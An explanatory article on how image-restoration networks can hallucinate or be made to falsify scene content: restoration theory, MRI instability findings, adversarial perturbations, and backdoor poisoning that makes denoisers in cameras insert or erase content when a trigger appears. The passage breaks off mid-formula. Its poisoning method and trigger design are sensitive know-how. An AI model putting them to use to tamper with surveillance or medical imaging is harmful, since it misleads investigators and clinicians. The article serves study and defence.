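# How image-denoising and restoration networks can be made to alter what a picture shows

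## What do denoising and restoration networks do, and where do they sit in a camera?

An image restoration network is a neural network that estimates the clean version of a degraded picture. The degradation may be sensor noise, blur, rain, haze or JPEG compression artefacts. A network that removes noise is called a denoiser. Over the past decade, restoration networks have replaced hand-designed filters in research, and manufacturers now build them into cameras. These networks can also be used to falsify pictures, because they can return a sharp, noise-free image whose scene content (the people, objects and text it shows) differs from what was in front of the lens. In *Neural Invisibility Cloak*, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained networks that erase a person wearing a particular cloak while still removing noise from the rest of the frame.

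### The restoration problem

Call the clean picture x and the picture that reaches the network y. In the simplest case noise adds to the clean values:

y = x + n,

where n holds one random number for each pixel and colour. Agnihotri, Gandikota and colleagues (2023), in *On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration*, write the general case as y = A(x), where A stands for any degradation, including those, such as blur, that mix neighbouring pixels. Recovering x would mean undoing A, and usually no exact way to do so exists, because many different clean pictures could have led to the same y. Every restoration method therefore has to bring in some knowledge of what pictures usually look like.

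In older methods, engineers supplied that knowledge by writing down a model of the noise and a rule about natural images (for instance, that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values). An algorithm then searched for a picture that fitted both. Zhu and colleagues note that such methods work well as long as the noise follows the assumed distribution, but struggle with real noise and distortions, which are hard to model accurately.

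A network gets its knowledge from examples. Its developers collect pairs (y, x) of degraded and clean pictures and search for the parameters θ that minimise the average, over all pairs, of

L(f_θ(y), x).

Here f_θ(y) is the network's output and L is the reconstruction loss, which measures how far the output is from the clean picture x, pixel by pixel. A common choice is the L1 loss, the mean of the absolute differences |f_θ(y) − x|. An optimiser works through the pairs and adjusts θ in small steps to reduce the loss. After training, θ stays fixed and the network needs only y.

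Photographing the same moment with and without the degradation is hard, so researchers often make the pairs artificially. For denoising, Zhu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to clean photographs from public collections. For blur, Agnihotri and colleagues used GoPro, a set of 3,214 realistically blurred pictures with sharp counterparts from a high-speed camera, 2,103 for training and 1,111 for testing. A third kind of pair matches raw sensor data with the finished photograph from a professional camera, so the "clean" picture is little more than the better camera's rendering. However the pairs are made, the picture used as x is the network's only standard of correctness.

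### U-Net and Restormer

Two designs recur in the research on these attacks, and U-Net is the older. *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015) introduced it for outlining cells in microscope images rather than for restoration. The task requires the network to label every pixel. The network needs a wide view of a cell's surroundings to recognise the cell and fine detail to place its edge, and these needs conflict.

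The network meets both needs with two halves. The first, the encoder, applies two 3×3 convolutions (small filters that slide over the image), then keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block, which halves the width and height. At each halving it doubles the number of feature channels, the parallel maps that each record one kind of pattern. After four halvings, a map 512 pixels wide is 32 wide, and each position in it summarises a broad patch of the original. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the maps step by step, each time halving the number of channels and applying two more 3×3 convolutions. Shrinking the maps loses the exact position of edges and textures. Skip connections restore it by copying the encoder's maps at each resolution to the decoder, which joins them to its own. The original network has 23 convolutional layers, the last of which turns 64 features at each pixel into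 scores for the possible labels. For restoration, developers keep this structure but make the last layer output colour values instead of scores, and train the network with a reconstruction loss.

Convolutions are local, so each output pixel depends on a limited area of the input, called its receptive field. Ronneberger and colleagues used this limit to process very large images in tiles. For each tile, they gave the network a somewhat larger piece of the input, so the tiles joined without seams.

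*Restormer* (Zamir et al., 2021) addresses two weaknesses of convolutional networks: their limited receptive field, and filters that stay the same whatever the picture contains. Transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, avoid both through attention, in which the network computes from the input itself how strongly each element should draw on every other. The obvious elements in an image are its pixels, but applying attention to every pair of pixels takes a prohibitive amount of computation. A 512 by 512 picture has 262,144 pixels, so a table with one weight for each pair has about 69 billion entries. Doubling the picture's width and height multiplies the size of that table by sixteen.

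Restormer computes attention between channels instead. In a layer with N pixels and C channels, the network multiplies each pair of channels pixel by pixel and adds up the products over the image, which gives a C × C table of weights. With 48 channels, the table has 2,304 entries, however large the picture. Each entry is a sum over N pixels, so the computation needed to fill the table grows in proportion to N rather than N². Doubling the picture's width and height quadruples the computation.

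The network then uses the table to remix the channels at every pixel. Each output pixel thus depends on the whole picture, but distant pixels affect it only through mixing weights that all positions share. *Efficient Concertormer for Image Deblurring and Beyond* (Kuo, 2025) points out that shuffling the pixel positions in the same way in both inputs to the table leaves the table unchanged, so it holds hardly any information about where things are. Restormer has to get spatial arrangement from elsewhere, mainly from convolutions inside its blocks.

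Restormer still broadly resembles U-Net, as Agnihotri and colleagues note, with an encoder and a decoder that have four levels of resolution and skip connections between them. Zamir and colleagues trained it with the L1 loss. The network computes a correction, called the residual, and in its last step adds it to the input to produce the restored picture. For additive noise, the ideal residual is −n, the negative of the noise.

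### Measuring a restored picture

Researchers judge restoration with a handful of standard measures, and the same measures return when they judge attacks. The most common is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR. It starts from the root-mean-square error (RMSE) between the restored and the clean picture and expresses it in decibels relative to the largest possible pixel value, 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image:

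PSNR = 20 log10(255 / RMSE).

The usual benchmark for denoisers adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 25 grey levels. The noisy picture then has an RMSE of about 25 and a PSNR of 20 log10(255/25), or about 20.2 dB. On CBSD68, a standard test set of 68 colour photographs, Zamir and colleagues report about 31.8 dB for Restormer at this noise level, which corresponds to an RMSE of between six and seven grey levels.

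PSNR averages over all pixels, so a large error in a small area barely changes it. In a one-megapixel picture restored to 31.8 dB, an error of 100 grey levels throughout a 30-by-30-pixel patch, enough for a distant face or a licence plate, lowers the score by about 0.8 dB. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure their attack by computing the scores over the altered region alone.

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows, and reaches 1 when two pictures are identical. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds both pictures to a network trained for image recognition and measures the distance between the network's internal features for each; lower is better. LPIPS tends to penalise blurred texture more than PSNR does, because blur can remove detail that affects the features while leaving the average pixel error small.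 All three measures need the true clean picture, which is available to researchers but not to a camera's owner.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of pictures rather than two individual pictures. It summarises each set by the mean and covariance of its features and measures the distance between the two summaries, and again lower values are better. A low FID means that the pictures look realistic as a group, though individual pictures need not match their originals. Estimating it takes many samples; Zhu and colleagues set aside 10,000 images. FID suits inpainting, which fills a region with plausible content inferred from its surroundings, because the true content may be unrecoverable and a realistic result is then the most one can ask for.

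Before tampering with anything, Zhu and colleagues trained ordinary versions of both designs on four tasks. The figures give a sense of normal performance:

| Task | Network | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | U-Net | 33.4 | 0.915 | 0.189 |
| Denoising | Restormer | 33.8 | 0.920 | 0.174 |
| Rain removal | U-Net | 31.2 | 0.945 | 0.135 |
| Rain removal | Restormer | 33.3 | 0.964 | 0.099 |
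| Haze removal | U-Net | 27.4 | 0.961 | 0.060 |
| Haze removal | Restormer | 29.7 | 0.966 | 0.049 |
| Raw data to finished picture | U-Net | 20.6 | 0.732 | 0.286 |
| Raw data to finished picture | Restormer | 20.7 | 0.736 | 0.279 |

Restormer scores highest on every task, by about two decibels for rain and haze and by very little for the other two. It is also the smaller network in the same authors' denoising experiments, with 6.4 million parameters to the U-Net's 7.8 million. Scores are comparable only within a task. The values in the last two rows are probably low largely because the target is a photograph from a different camera, which no network could match pixel for pixel.

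### From the sensor to the viewer

A camera's sensor produces raw readings, which the image signal processor (ISP) turns into a viewable image. Hikvision's *The role of Artificial Intelligence to transform video imaging* (2024), a white paper from a large Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, lists noise reduction and white balance among the ISP's tasks, and describes a chip inside the camera powerful enough to run convolutional networks. In an AI-driven ISP, a neural network does some or all of the ISP's tasks.

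The finished picture then goes to a person, such as a guard at a monitor or an investigator going through last week's recordings, or to a downstream model, such as a detector that raises an alarm when someone enters a yard, a classifier, or a program that reads licence plates. Both receive only the ISP's output. Zhu and colleagues assume that the raw readings are temporary data, "neither saved nor passed to the applications". Many photographers' cameras can store raw files, but the assumption is reasonable for surveillance, because continuous video takes up so much space that manufacturers compete on shrinking even the finished version. In 2026 Hikvision advertised an encoding method that, in the company's own test, cut the data from a day of canteen footage by 49 per cent compared with the conventional version of the H.265 video standard. If the raw readings aren't kept, nobody can later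 check the stored picture against them.

The surveillance industry already sells AI-driven ISPs. Hikvision (2024), a large Chinese manufacturer, announced network cameras with a component named HikAI-ISP, which reduces noise and the trails behind moving objects. SecurityInformed (2025), a trade publication, described GeoVision cameras that use an AI-ISP to suppress noise in near-total darkness. Dahua (2026), another large Chinese manufacturer, launched a low-light range with "AI-ISP 2.0", intended for factories, farms, car parks and residential courtyards. Dahua says the model has billions of parameters and was trained on hundreds of thousands of items.

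These are sales claims, and the parameter count is somewhat suspect. A network with a billion parameters would be more than a hundred times the size of the Restormer that Zhu and colleagues trained, and it would have to process live video inside a camera. Dahua also does not name the architecture or the source of the training data in its announcement. The announcements do establish that commercial security cameras now use trained networks to process images between the sensor and the recording, but not that any of these products uses a U-Net or a Restormer, or that anyone has tampered with one.

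Phones are another natural place to use the technology, and researchers have worked on this since at least 2020, when Ignatov and colleagues proposed replacing a phone's entire ISP with a single network. The raw-to-finished task in the table above comes from their Zurich dataset. Their work shows what is technically possible, but it isn't evidence that any particular phone on sale contains such a network.

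### Ways to interfere, and who could do it

An attacker can make a restoration network produce wrong output by tampering with the network or with the picture it receives. Tampering with the network usually creates a backdoor, which is behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the network restores pictures about as well as one without a backdoor, so ordinary quality tests reveal little. One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker changes some of the training examples but leaves the training procedure unchanged. An attacker who runs the training can also change the loss function.

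An adversarial perturbation needs no tampering with the network at all. It is a small change δ to the input, computed to make an untampered network produce a wrong output. Agnihotri and colleagues define it for restoration as the solution of an optimisation problem:

choose δ to maximise L(f_θ(y + δ), x), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The attacker changes the input picture to increase the same loss that the developer reduced by changing the network's parameters. The bound ε keeps the change too small to notice. In the experiments it is about 8/255, so no pixel value changes by more than roughly eight grey levels, a third of the standard deviation of the benchmark noise above. Maximizing this loss only makes the restoration bad, so an attacker who wants a particular false picture has to put a different target into the formula.

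These methods suit people in different positions, and the supplier of the model has the most power. Training takes data and computing resources that many companies lack, so they buy a trained network from a vendor or download one from a public model-sharing site. Zhu and colleagues mainly consider a malicious vendor or trainer who controls the training data, schedule and loss, but not the architecture or the software that later runs the network. An insider at an honest manufacturer could occupy the same position. A vendor who also controlled the camera's software could get a similar effect by adding a separate program to find and paint over people, but that program would use extra computing time and memory. A backdoor is stored in the network's parameter values, so the network runs exactly as fast as before.

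An attacker who supplies training data has less control, because they can only put altered examples into a collection that someone else will use for training. Zhu and colleagues assume that such an attacker can alter at most 10 per cent of the collection. In both cases, somebody must later bring the trigger into the camera's view, but that person needs no access to the camera's electronics.

An attacker who alters the input does not need to influence training, but must reach the data between the sensor and the network. This is difficult in a sealed camera. It is much easier when restoration happens later, in software that accepts image files from outside, because whoever supplies the file controls every pixel of y. The attacker also needs a way to compute δ. The standard methods use the network's gradients, which requires a copy of its parameters or a good substitute for them.

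## Why can a network trained to remove noise change what a picture shows?

A denoiser can only estimate the clean picture, because many clean pictures could have produced the same noisy one. The network fills in what the noisy picture leaves uncertain using patterns learned from its training pictures. The result can therefore include something that was never in the scene, or omit something that was.

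### How the training loss shapes the estimate

Bayes' rule describes how the evidence in the noisy picture combines with prior knowledge about pictures:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x).

The prior p(x) is the probability of a clean picture x before the noisy picture y is seen. The likelihood p(y | x) is the probability that noise would turn x into y. Their product, rescaled to add up to one over all x, is the posterior p(x | y), the probability of each clean picture given y. A denoiser doesn't calculate these probabilities, but training reduces its average loss over many pairs of clean and noisy pictures, and for each y the output with the lowest average loss is a summary of the posterior that depends on the loss function.

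The output that minimises expected squared error is the mean of the possible true values, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a pixel near an edge is equally likely to have a true value of 50 or 200. An output of 50 is right half the time and off by 150 otherwise, for a mean squared error of 11,250. An output of 125 is always off by 75, which gives 5,625. No other output does better, so training pushes the network towards 125, a grey that matches neither possible value. Over a whole region, outlines and textures that differ between plausible pictures average out, and the region looks blurred.

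*Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack* (Ning, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes Noise2Noise, a denoiser trained with noisy pictures as targets instead of clean ones. This works because the network learns to return the mean of the possible targets. The noise in the targets averages to zero, so that mean is the clean picture.

Restormer was trained with the L1 loss, which measures absolute error, so its best output for each pixel is the median of the plausible values. Raising the output by one grey level brings it closer to every plausible value above it and takes it further from every value below, so the error stops falling once half the probability lies on each side. The median avoids some of the in-between greys that the mean produces, but it applies to each pixel separately, so the pixels together may match none of the plausible images.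 Suppose a thin dark wire against a bright sky is equally likely to run along any of three neighbouring rows of pixels. The mean would show a smear three rows wide with a third of the wire's contrast, while the median would show only sky, because each row has a two-thirds probability of being sky. The median also removes fine texture when each pixel's plausible values spread evenly from dark to light, because neighbouring pixels then all become a similar middling grey.

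Developers can reduce the blur with generative training, which rewards realistic-looking output, but some of the sharp detail is then a guess. A network that returned 50 or 200 at random for the edge pixel in the example would be wrong half the time. Its mean squared error would be 11,250, twice that of the unrealistic grey. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) proved a related result for generative restoration models in general: perfect perceptual quality entails at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the restoration problem.

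### A faint patch with two possible contents

An example shows how little it can take to change the estimate. A patch of 100 pixels has two possible clean versions, A and B, that differ by 10 grey levels at every pixel. A might be a bare wall and B the same wall with a faint stain. Both are equally likely before the noisy patch is observed, and the noise has a standard deviation of 25 grey levels.

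The likelihood of a pixel value at distance d from its clean value is proportional to exp(−d²/(2 · 25²)). If the observed patch matches A exactly, every pixel has d = 0 under A and d = 10 under B, so each pixel favours A by a factor of exp(100/1250) = e^0.08, or about 1.08 to 1. One pixel is very weak evidence, but the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so the factors multiply. 100 pixels favour A by e^8, or about 3,000 to 1.

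Now move every pixel s grey levels from A towards B. The logarithm of the odds for A becomes 8 − 1.6s. An ideal denoiser for squared error, one that returns the exact posterior mean, responds as follows:

| Shift per pixel (grey levels) | Odds | Output's distance from A, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 to 1 for A | 0.0 |
| 4 | about 5 to 1 for A | 1.7 |
| 5 | even | 5.0 |
| 6 | about 5 to 1 for B | 8.3 |
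| 8 | about 120 to 1 for B | 9.9 |
| 10 | about 3,000 to 1 for B | 10.0 |

A shift of 5 levels, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, removes all the evidence for A, and a shift of 10 replaces it with equally strong evidence for B. These small shifts matter because all 100 pixels change in the same direction, whereas random noise mostly cancels out. Averaged over the patch, the noise has a standard deviation of only 25/√100 = 2.5 levels, so a shift of 5 is twice the size of a typical chance error. Even without an attacker, random noise makes the evidence favour B in about 2.3 per cent of noisy pictures of A.

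The prior can have the same effect as a shift. If pictures like B were 10,000 times as common as pictures like A, the posterior probability of B would be more than 3 times that of A, even for an observation that matched A exactly. An ideal denoiser can therefore remove a rare feature from a picture even when the evidence for it is intact.

By the same arithmetic, high-contrast content is harder to change. Making two versions of a picture equally likely takes a shift of half the difference between them. Letters 100 grey levels darker than their background would need a shift of 50 levels per pixel, which is twice the standard deviation of the noise and easy to see. With an ideal denoiser, a change well below the noise can therefore alter only faint content. A small perturbation can change a licence plate photographed in good light only if the network falls short of the ideal.

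### Three causes of false content

False content can have three causes, which often occur together. The input may lack the information needed to tell one scene from another. It may contain relevant information that happens to support the wrong scene, as in the example above, and then even an ideal estimator returns a false picture. Or the network may respond to a small change much more strongly than an ideal estimator would. A better network could remove only this third cause, because the other two lie in the input.

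An ideal estimator also amplifies some changes, which makes it easy to confuse with a faulty network. In the table, raising the input from 4 to 6 levels changes the output by 6.6. A faulty network amplifies changes even where the input leaves little doubt about the clean image.

### When the input lacks the information

Digital zoom is a clear case of missing information. A fourfold zoom must turn each recorded pixel into 16. If the recorded value is the average over a block of 4 by 4 finer pixels, adding any pattern that averages to zero over that block doesn't change the recorded value. The set of such changes is called the kernel, or null space, of the degradation A. A network can fill in the block only with patterns that were common in its training pictures.

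Researchers call the result a hallucination when it looks realistic but is false. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) show when hallucinations are unavoidable. For each measurement y, the feasible set contains every realistic picture that could have produced y with noise below a fixed bound. If the set holds one picture with a certain detail and another without it, a method that returns a single picture for y must be wrong about one of them, however it was trained, because its input is the same in both cases.

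Their theorems give upper and lower limits on the size of false details. What they call the worst-case kernel size is roughly the widest distance across any feasible set. A method whose outputs are always realistic and consistent with the measurements cannot add a false detail larger than this. Some small false details are inevitable if a method is too stable, meaning that its output hardly changes when the measurement does, or if its outputs are consistent with the measurement but vary too little. These limits depend on the degradation and the set of realistic pictures, not on the network's design. However, a real network's outputs may not be consistent with the measurements, and it can then add larger false details.

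*Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which neural processing of the kind now entering phone cameras altered the content of photographs. A zoom network turned the R and M on a distant licence plate into A and N, and made an 8 look like a B. On another plate, "GQB" became "608". In a photograph of distant text, "mail" became "mall", and a closer photograph confirmed the original word. Low-light enhancement made a QR code unreadable. One zoom network showed a person's eye as brown before its developers added generative training, and as green afterwards.

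Masud and colleagues, most of them at Samsung's AI laboratory in Toronto, selected the text examples by hand and measured no error rate. They used publicly available networks because outsiders can rarely obtain the intermediate pictures inside a phone's ISP. Their examples therefore show that such errors occur, but not how often phone owners encounter them. They regard most invented content, such as crisper edges and texture, as harmless, and attribute the serious cases to zoom and low-light modules trained with perceptual or generative losses. The early stages of an ISP, including denoising, aim to recover the signal and are less prone to inventing content. This fits the analysis of the losses above, since a denoiser trained only with a reconstruction loss tends to blur or drop uncertain detail rather than make up a sharp substitute.

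Medical imaging has the same problem, with more at stake. A magnetic resonance (MRI) scanner measures the strengths of the wave patterns that add up to an image. To shorten the scan, operators measure only a fraction of these patterns and a network fills in the rest. The review *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* warns that the risk of hallucination grows as scanners take fewer samples, and that over-smoothing can hide subtle findings. Iagaru and colleagues quote a clinical evaluation of Deep Resolve Boost, a reconstruction method applied to accelerated brain scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5 per cent of cases, but new artefacts of any kind appeared in 84.8 per cent of the accelerated sequences. In two patients the artefacts looked like possible lesions, and other scans from the same examinations confirmed that there were none.

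For most networks no such rate exists. *CHEM* (2025) observes that common measures of hallucination score a whole model and do not locate the regions at risk. *HalluGen* (2025) found no earlier restoration benchmark that marks where the false details are. According to *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026), measures computed over a full image can miss a hallucination in a small area, for much the same reason that PSNR does.

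### When the input supports the wrong picture

A false detail in the output can come from a flaw in the input rather than from hallucination by the network. *Deeper, Sharper, Faster* (2024) reports on a transformer that sharpens and denoises pictures of galaxies. Some restored single exposures showed compact points of light that were absent from much deeper combined exposures of the same sky. The unrestored pictures had raised pixel values at those same spots, perhaps from outliers in the noise, uncorrected bad pixels or leftover traces of cosmic rays. In a separate test, the astronomers artificially degraded James Webb Space Telescope pictures, so they knew the true content. Every point of light in the restored versions had a counterpart in the originals.

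The network probably did about what an ideal estimator would do, since a small bright spot in the data is usually a star. This is an example of the two-version patch that arose by chance, without an attacker. An attacker who can edit the input could add such a spot deliberately, and a better network would not necessarily remove it.

### When the network amplifies small changes

Researchers have to rule out the other two causes before attributing a failure to the network itself. *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2019) did this by running sparse regularisation on the same data. This classical method learns nothing from examples. It searches for a picture that fits the measurements and can be built from a few elements, such as edges at different scales. If it recovers the right image where a network fails, the data contained the information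 needed.

The team tested six published networks for MRI and computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs a slice of the body from X-ray measurements along many lines. In one test they searched for a tiny change r to the image that altered the output as much as possible, by maximising

½‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²,

where λ penalises large changes; in a variant they measured the output's distance from the true image instead. In another test they added playing-card symbols and letters to the image, as stand-ins for a small tumour, and checked whether these survived. They also gave the networks more measurements than in training, which ought to help.

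| Network | Training data | Tiny perturbations | Added symbols | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI | Heart scans | Severe artefacts | Preserved | Quality rises |
| AUTOMAP | Brain scans | Severe artefacts; a symbol fades out | Preserved | Cannot accept them |
| MRI-VN | Knee scans | Misleading artefacts | Partly degraded | Quality levels off |
| Med 50 | Medical CT images | Moderate instability | Not reported | Quality falls |
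| DAGAN | Brain scans | Not reported | Heavily blurred | Quality falls |
| Ell 50 | Drawings of ellipses | Not reported | Lost | Quality falls most |

Deep MRI's artefacts grew with the perturbation. The largest produced an image that any clinician would reject, but the smallest, which was invisible to the eye, produced one that was plausible but incorrect. Networks that were highly stable in one of the first two tests tended to be highly unstable in the other. This makes sense because a network has to be sensitive to small differences in its input to preserve a small symbol, and that sensitivity can also let a small perturbation affect the output.

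The classical method withstood the perturbations in these demonstrations, but the comparison slightly favors it. Antun and colleagues computed each perturbation against a network and then reused it on the classical method, so they did not find the worst case for that method. They also showed selected images rather than failure rates, and left open whether harmful perturbations are rare in practice.

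Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, explain why instability is so common when measurements are incomplete. Suppose a network accurately recovers two pictures, x and x′, that differ mainly in a detail that A almost erases. The two outputs then differ by about ‖x − x′‖, but the inputs differ only by ‖A(x − x′)‖. Somewhere between the two inputs, the network must therefore amplify changes by a factor of at least about

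‖x − x′‖ / ‖A(x − x′)‖.

If two pictures are 100 units apart and their measurements are 1 unit apart, a network that recovers both pictures amplifies the difference by a factor of about 100. This argument does not depend on the network's architecture. Developers have to trade detail against stability, because a network that recovers more detail that barely affects the measurements has to be more unstable. For a large class of MRI-like problems, adding two training examples can provably be enough to destabilise a network.

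Random noise can cause this kind of failure without an attacker. Gottschling and colleagues drew 100 samples of random noise, added each to an image, and picked by eye the one that made Deep MRI's output worst. That output had a false dark area. A false dark area appeared again when they repeated the experiment with 20 new samples, and again with a single one. They tested only one image and one network, but the result agrees with their proof that harmful perturbations have a nonzero probability under reasonable models of random noise.

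Other researchers have disagreed about how fragile these networks are. Ning and colleagues cite work by Genzel and co-authors arguing that networks which output whole signals are resilient to adversarial perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations* (2022) called the evidence inconclusive and tested perturbations aimed at regions with diagnosed disease. Noise about as large as the scanner's own thermal noise badly degraded those regions and sometimes changed features that matter for diagnosis. Very small rotations of the image could have similar effects. A network may therefore be robust on average and still fail in the few regions a doctor is examining.

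How much of this applies to denoising is less clear. In pure denoising, A leaves the picture unchanged, so ‖A(x − x′)‖ equals ‖x − x′‖ and the ratio above is 1. Incomplete measurement therefore does not force a denoiser to be unstable, as it can with an MRI or zoom network. Denoisers are fragile anyway. When Ning and colleagues added perturbations that left the noise looking almost exactly like ordinary Gaussian noise, the output of DnCNN, a widely used convolutional denoiser, lost more than 4 dB of PSNR and showed obvious artefacts. BM3D, a classical denoiser, showed some resistance, which suggests a fault in the networks. However, a drop in PSNR alone does not mean that the scene content has changed.

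### What training leaves open

A developer trains the network to reduce the loss on the training pairs, then tests it on similar pictures. Neither step determines what the network does with other inputs. For example, Ell 50 has the same architecture as Med 50 but was trained only on pictures of ellipses, and it erased every symbol that Antun and colleagues added. In a similar experiment, Gottschling and colleagues gave a CT network trained on ellipses an image that also contained a bird and a logo. The network washed out both and distorted a nearby ellipse, the only kind of shape it had learned to reconstruct.

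Networks can also lose rare features in realistic data. At a 2019 competition for accelerated knee MRI, leading networks failed to reconstruct some small abnormalities, including a tear in the meniscus, the cartilage pad inside the joint. In *Addressing The False Negative Problem of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, Cheng, Calivà and colleagues (2020) considered whether the shortened scan had lost the information altogether, or whether the information was still present but faint and too uncommon in the training data.

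Cheng's team tested this with artificial features, and Calivá, Cheng and colleagues (2020) extended the work in *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*. For each image, they placed random shapes of 10 connected pixels at 11 random positions near the centre, one at a time, and kept the one that the network reconstructed worst. They counted it as lost if the error in and around the shape exceeded a threshold. In more than 99 per cent of cases, the shape left a measurable trace in the shortened scan. Yet a U-Net lost it in 89 per cent of images when the scan was four times faster than normal, and in 93 per cent when it was eight times faster. I-RIM, which had won the competition, lost it in 11 per cent of images at the slower of these speeds and 91 per cent at the faster.

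These rates describe the worst of 11 attempts, not a typical lesion. If the attempts were independent, a rate of 89 per cent would mean that a single random shape is lost about 18 per cent of the time, which is still high. The authors chose the threshold themselves. A measurable trace also does not guarantee that enough information survived to reconstruct the shape.

Their retraining experiment is more convincing. The team trained the U-Net further on images containing these artificial shapes, with extra weight on reconstructing them. At fourfold acceleration, the share of lost shapes fell from 89 to 3.4 per cent, so the scan had contained enough information to reconstruct most of them. Retraining helped much less with real lesions. At fourfold acceleration, the retrained U-Net reconstructed them no more accurately than the original did, probably because the artificial shapes did not resemble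 them closely enough.

Retraining the U-Net barely changed its ordinary quality scores. PSNR fell from 31.85 dB to 31.78 dB, and SSIM fell from 0.721 to 0.719. Someone comparing the two networks by these scores would have called them equivalent, although one erased most of the test shapes and the other kept nearly all of them.

Calivá and colleagues used this freedom to make a network more faithful, but a malicious trainer can use it to make one less faithful. The optimiser can fit one behaviour to ordinary pictures and another to pictures that contain a trigger, with little conflict between the two, as long as the network can distinguish the two kinds of input. The cloak-erasing networks of Zhu and colleagues combine good denoising with a second behaviour in this way. The limit to faint content doesn't apply to them, because it holds for an estimator whose training rewarded the true picture,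 and a malicious trainer can reward a false picture even when the input plainly shows the true one.

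## How can a planted trigger make a network output a picture chosen in advance?

The simplest way to train a network to output a false picture is to put that picture among the training pairs. The attacker takes some pairs of a degraded picture y and a clean picture x, adds a trigger to y, and replaces x with a picture of their choice. Training treats these pairs like all the others. If the attack succeeds, the network returns the attacker's picture whenever the input contains the trigger.

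The method comes from attacks on classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Write g(y, t) for the picture y with the trigger t added, for instance as a sticker pasted over one corner. Someone who plants a backdoor in a classifier wants

f(g(y, t)) = k for every picture y,

where k is a category of the attacker's choice. For a restoration network, Zhu and colleagues write the corresponding aim as

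f(g(y, t)) = z for every picture y,

where z is a whole picture. The formulas look alike, but the second demands far more of the network. A classifier with 1,000 categories only has to pick one of them. A colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers, and the network has to get nearly all of them right.

### How far a trigger can reach

A classifier usually combines evidence from the whole picture, so a small trigger almost anywhere in the picture can change its answer. In a convolutional restoration network, the receptive field limits the trigger's reach. If the field has radius R, an input pixel influences only output pixels fewer than R rows and fewer than R columns away. Output pixels outside that range of the trigger receive the same input whether or not the trigger is present, so their values cannot change.

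Training such a network to output a whole false picture, z, can also spoil its normal work. Far from the trigger, the input is ordinary scenery, and the training target is the true picture in most pairs but z in the altered ones. If the attacker has altered one pair in ten and the loss is squared error, the output that minimizes the loss there is nine parts true scene to one part z, so every restored photograph contains a faint copy of z. With the L1 loss, z doesn't appear there, because the best output is the target used in most pairs, the true scene.

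Zhu and colleagues therefore use a smaller target, which the network lays over the restored scene around the trigger. The trigger's top row can influence R − 1 rows above it, and its bottom row R − 1 rows below it. The target's height h therefore obeys

h ≤ h_trigger + 2(R − 1),

and the same limit holds for its width. With a trigger 16 pixels high and R = 50, the target can be at most 16 + 98 = 114 pixels high. In a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, a square target of that size covers about 5 per cent of the area. The practical limit is probably tighter, because a pixel in the target's outermost row has only one row of the trigger within reach, which may be too little to recognise the trigger by.

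The trigger's position also determines where the target appears. Convolutional filters are the same everywhere in the picture, but each output pixel near the trigger is at a particular offset from it, and the network can learn which part of the target belongs at which offset. The target then moves with the trigger.

Zhu and colleagues tested planted triggers on a convolutional denoiser. In one example, the network drew a stop sign where there was none. In others, one or two stickers made it hide a real stop sign behind large squares. They report little effect on ordinary denoising, but this was a feasibility test, and they give example pictures rather than success rates.

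The two results differ in how convincing they are as forgeries. A stored picture of a stop sign may look real because the sign has its own outline and colours and could plausibly stand in many places. To hide a sign convincingly, the network has to show what lies behind it, which differs from scene to scene. Zhu and colleagues concede that the squares would look suspicious to a human viewer.

### Published variants

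Other researchers have changed the trigger, the target and the task. *I2I Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) attacks denoising and super-resolution, which makes a larger, more detailed picture from a small one. *AS-FIBA* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2024) attacks face restoration, which repairs blurred or damaged portraits. *BadRefSR* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attacks super-resolution networks that take detail from a second picture, called the reference. *BadSR* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) attacks ordinary super-resolution networks and tries to make the altered training pictures look normal.

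| Attack | Task | Trigger sits in | Target | Success with trigger | Ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Denoising (DPIR network) | Noisy picture | One unrelated picture | SSIM to target 0.999 | SSIM 0.894 before and after |
| Jiang and colleagues | Super-resolution (DPIR network) | Small picture | One unrelated picture | LPIPS to target 0.005 | LPIPS rises from 0.075 to 0.077 |
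| Song and colleagues | Face restoration (average of six networks) | Damaged portrait | Blurred version of the same face | 82% | 96% still count as restored |
| Yang and colleagues | Super-resolution with a reference (MASA-SR network) | Reference picture | One unrelated picture | SSIM to target 0.955 | PSNR falls from 25.9 to 25.0 dB |
| Guo and colleagues | Super-resolution (five networks) | Small picture | Features of a chosen picture | 81–90% | PSNR falls by at most 0.2 dB |

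The success figures are not comparable between rows. An SSIM of 0.999 means the output is almost identical to the attacker's picture, while the percentages are the share of outputs that pass a looser test.

### Triggers that cover the whole picture

Jiang and colleagues get round the receptive-field limit with a faint pattern that covers the entire input, so that every output pixel has part of the trigger nearby. Before tampering with the network, they compute the pattern t by minimising

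‖f(y + t) − z‖

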